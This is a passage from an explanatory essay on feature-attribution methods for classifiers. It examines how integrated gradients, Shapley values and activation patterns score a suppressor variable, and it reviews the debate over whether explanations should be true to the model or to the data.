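For a linear function, integrated gradients multiplies each weight by the feature's distance from the baseline. (The formula that Wilming and colleagues print contains squares of the feature values, which appears to be a mistake, but x2's score is non-zero in general either way.)

The marginal and conditional Shapley values differ in how they treat features whose values are not yet revealed. The marginal version averages the output over values drawn without regard to the known features. The conditional version draws them from their distribution given the known features, so it accounts for correlations, but it still gives x2 a score of −0.13. This score is the average of x2's contributions in the two possible orders. If x2 is revealed first, the expected output stays at 0, so x2 contributes 0. If x1 = 2 is revealed first, the expected output is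 0.95, and learning that x2 = 1 changes it by −0.26, to 0.69, because more of x1 is noise than average.

Wilming and colleagues found a Shapley variant that gives x2 a score of zero. It keeps the trained weights and multiplies each by the feature's correlation with the label, which is zero for x2. When they trained a separate model for each set of features, x2's score was not zero.

Deletion tests cannot detect the problem. Removing x2 from the formula raises the mean squared error by 0.25, so x2 counts as important in the test, and methods perform better when they give it a high score.

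Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) tested the same effect on artificial 8-by-8-pixel images in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*. The class signal occupied the upper left and lower left corners. A disturbance unrelated to the class occupied the upper left and upper right, so pixels in the upper right could help the classifier only by cancelling the disturbance. They generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images each at several signal strengths and trained linear classifiers, which reached nearly perfect accuracy with the strongest signal. Many explanation methods still highlighted the upper right corner. They also measured how well each method's scores separated pixels with a class signal from the rest, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. LIME levelled off at around 0.6, while the methods that best used the data's correlations came close to 1. They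 do not claim that these numbers hold elsewhere, and how often suppressors matter in practice is unknown.

### Activation patterns

One of the successful methods was the linear activation pattern, which Haufe and others proposed in 2014. It scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output. For a linear function with weights w and data with covariance matrix C, the scores are

a = C·w.

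In the two-feature problem, the variance of x1 is 1 + 0.8 = 1.8, the variance of x2 is 0.5 and their covariance is 0.506. The scores are therefore

x1: 1.8·0.703 − 0.506·0.711 = 0.91,
x2: 0.506·0.703 − 0.5·0.711 = 0.

(The published formula gives 0.20 for x1 because it uses the covariance of the noise alone. The score of x2 is zero in both cases.)

The score of x2 is zero only if the classifier removes exactly the right amount of x2. If a penalty on large weights had left x2 with a weight of −0.5, its score would be 0.506·0.703 − 0.25, or about 0.11, even though x2 is still independent of the label. Taking the covariance with the true label would make the score zero again, but the scores would then describe the data and not the classifier.

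The pattern also gives the same scores for every input. Neural-network versions can produce a separate map for each image, but in the benchmark these maps closely resembled the average map and barely reflected the individual image. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extends the idea to individual predictions of non-linear models.

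### The covariance-weighted entropy score on the same problem

Gat and colleagues did not report a test of their covariance-weighted score on this problem, so the following calculation is not theirs. Within a class y is constant, so the class covariance matrix S is here the covariance of the noise. The gradient of the best classifier's probability is always a multiple of w, and up to a common positive factor the scores are

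scoreᵢ = (S·w)ᵢ · wᵢ.

| Score, up to a common factor in each row | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent noise | 0.494 | 0.506 |
| Noise with the class covariance | 0.142 | 0 |

With independent noise, the suppressor again scores slightly higher. With noise that has the class covariance, its score is exactly zero because (S·w)₂ = 0, as in the activation pattern.

For a linear decision function, the score is thus the feature's weight times its activation pattern. It is zero if the classifier ignores the feature or if the feature is uncorrelated with the output. In their benchmark paper, Wilming and colleagues similarly suggested combining two maps to keep only the features that both influence the model and are associated with the label. A zero then does not distinguish a suppressor from a feature that the classifier does not use.

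The result is also sensitive to the diagonal noise that Gat and colleagues recommend adding when S cannot be inverted. Adding an amount λ raises the score of x2 from 0 to 0.506·λ. With λ = 0.01, x2 gets about 3% of the score of x1, and with λ = 0.1, it gets about 26%.

The noise distorts the scores more in the simplest suppressor problem, which Gjølbye and colleagues use as an illustration. In this problem, x1 = s + d and x2 = d, where s is the signal and d a disturbance, so x1 − x2 recovers the signal exactly. If s is the label, x1 and x2 differ only by a constant within each class. Noise with the class covariance then moves both features by the same amount, which never changes the output, so both score zero. S also cannot be inverted here, and after the recommended correction both features score λ, so the informative feature ties with the suppressor. The covariance of the whole dataset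 would avoid the tie, because it includes the variation in s.

### The call for formal problem definitions

Haufe and colleagues see suppressors as a symptom of a wider problem, which is that researchers design an algorithm first and look for uses afterwards. The inventors of LIME, for example, did not define which features it should highlight. Haufe and colleagues write that in such cases "the method defines the problem it solves", and nobody can show that the method's answer is wrong. They regard the axioms for integrated gradients as useful sanity checks but not as a definition of a correct explanation.

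Haufe and colleagues want researchers to first find out what users need to know and turn that need into a formal problem with a criterion of correctness. Researchers should then design a method, analyse it mathematically and test it on data for which they know the right answer, leaving improvements to properties such as robustness until last. Haufe and colleagues accept that this will produce several kinds of explanation, each with its own standard of correctness. A regulator may ask whether sex unduly affects hiring decisions, a physician whether a diagnosis relies on a confounded feature, and a developer which features the model does not use and could do without. Haufe and colleagues argue that no single explanation can serve all three.

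The regulator's case shows why scores computed from the model alone may not be enough. Suppose a disease is equally common in men and women, but the normal level of the blood marker that indicates it differs between them. A classifier that subtracts the normal level for the patient's sex gives sex a non-zero weight, and this makes it more accurate. Another classifier might give sex the same weight because it had learned to treat one sex as more likely to be ill. Since the weight is the same in both cases, the regulator needs the data to tell them apart.

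Even the data may not be enough to answer the question about the world. In the two-feature problem, the smallest change that brings the input (2, 1) to the decision boundary moves it to about (1.51, 1.49), so half of the recommended change is an increase in x2. Increasing x2 would change the classifier's output but could not change y. Changing x1 would not change y either, because y influences x1 and not the other way round. As an example of a formal problem definition, Haufe and colleagues cite work by Karimi and others, which defines recourse as the smallest set of real interventions that leads to the desired output, given a model of what causes what. This definition led to a proof that solving the problem in general requires perfect knowledge of those causes, which observational data cannot supply.

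### The case for reporting the suppressor

An explanation of a model should arguably report x2, because the output depends on it. A developer who dropped x2 because the activation pattern gives it a score of zero would see accuracy fall from 97% to 87%. If the instrument that measures x2 drifted upwards by 1, accuracy would fall to about 75%. The developer could anticipate both problems from the gradient, but not from the activation pattern.

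Versions of this reply predate the 2026 paper and come from a dispute over Shapley values. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) favoured the marginal version in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that they objected to the conditional version on the grounds that it confuses association with causation. It also reports that Aas, Jullum and Løland preferred the conditional version because the marginal one evaluates the model at combinations of features that never occur in the data.

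Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argued that the choice depends on the application. Their example of when to be true to the model was a classifier that predicts whether borrowers will default. They ranked each applicant's features by both versions, then replaced up to ten of them, in order, with their average values. The predicted odds of default fell much further with the marginal ranking. This result was nearly guaranteed, because for a linear model the marginal Shapley value is exactly the effect of setting a feature to its average. It also shows only a change in the prediction, not that an applicant who made these changes would be more likely to repay.

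For the data side, they used measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They trained a sparse linear model, which tends to use one gene from a correlated group and leave out the others. The conditional version recovered more of the 40 genes because it gives credit to genes that the model left out. It also gave body mass index a non-zero score in a model that predicted deaths within five years without using that feature, because body mass index is correlated with features the model did use. That score is wrong as a description of the model's formula, but it could help reveal that a model relies on proxies for a sensitive feature that someone deliberately excluded.

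*Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) makes the same distinction and recommends the marginal version for explaining a model and the conditional version for exploring data. But neither version has the statistical association property, since they give x2 scores of −0.71 and −0.13. An explanation can therefore be "true to the data" in Chen and colleagues' sense without meeting Haufe and colleagues' requirement.

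The two sides are mostly answering different questions. Chen and colleagues defend the marginal version as a measure of a feature's impact on the model's output, and a non-zero score for x2 is correct in that sense. The statistical association property concerns association with the true label, for which the correct score is zero. Wilming and colleagues concede that knowing a feature's influence on the model can be useful for debugging. They object that correlated features cannot vary separately in real data, so changing one at a time gives limited insight into how the model behaves in use. This objection is fair for typical inputs but weak for faults, since a typing error or a drifting instrument changes one feature without the others.

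The claim that the property is necessary for all the usual purposes is too strong. Suppose two genes are each switched on or off at random, and a disease occurs exactly when one is on and the other is off. Each gene alone is independent of the disease, so a method with the property must score both zero, even though together they determine the disease. Yet Haufe and colleagues list discovering complex interactions between genes as one purpose of explanations. Wilming and colleagues acknowledged in their benchmark paper that the information may lie in the dependencies between features, and left a definition for such cases to future work.

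Even the suppressor is informative about the label once x1 is known. For an input with x1 = 1, the probability that y is +1 is 0.999 if x2 is 0 and below 0.001 if x2 is 2. In the medical example, a doctor who has already measured the blood pressure also needs to know the patient's age. A definition of association that covered features in combination would therefore no longer exclude suppressors. Martin and Haufe (2026) argue in *cc-Shapley* that measuring the importance of features in combination requires causal knowledge of how the data arose. A classifier's gradients do not contain that knowledge.
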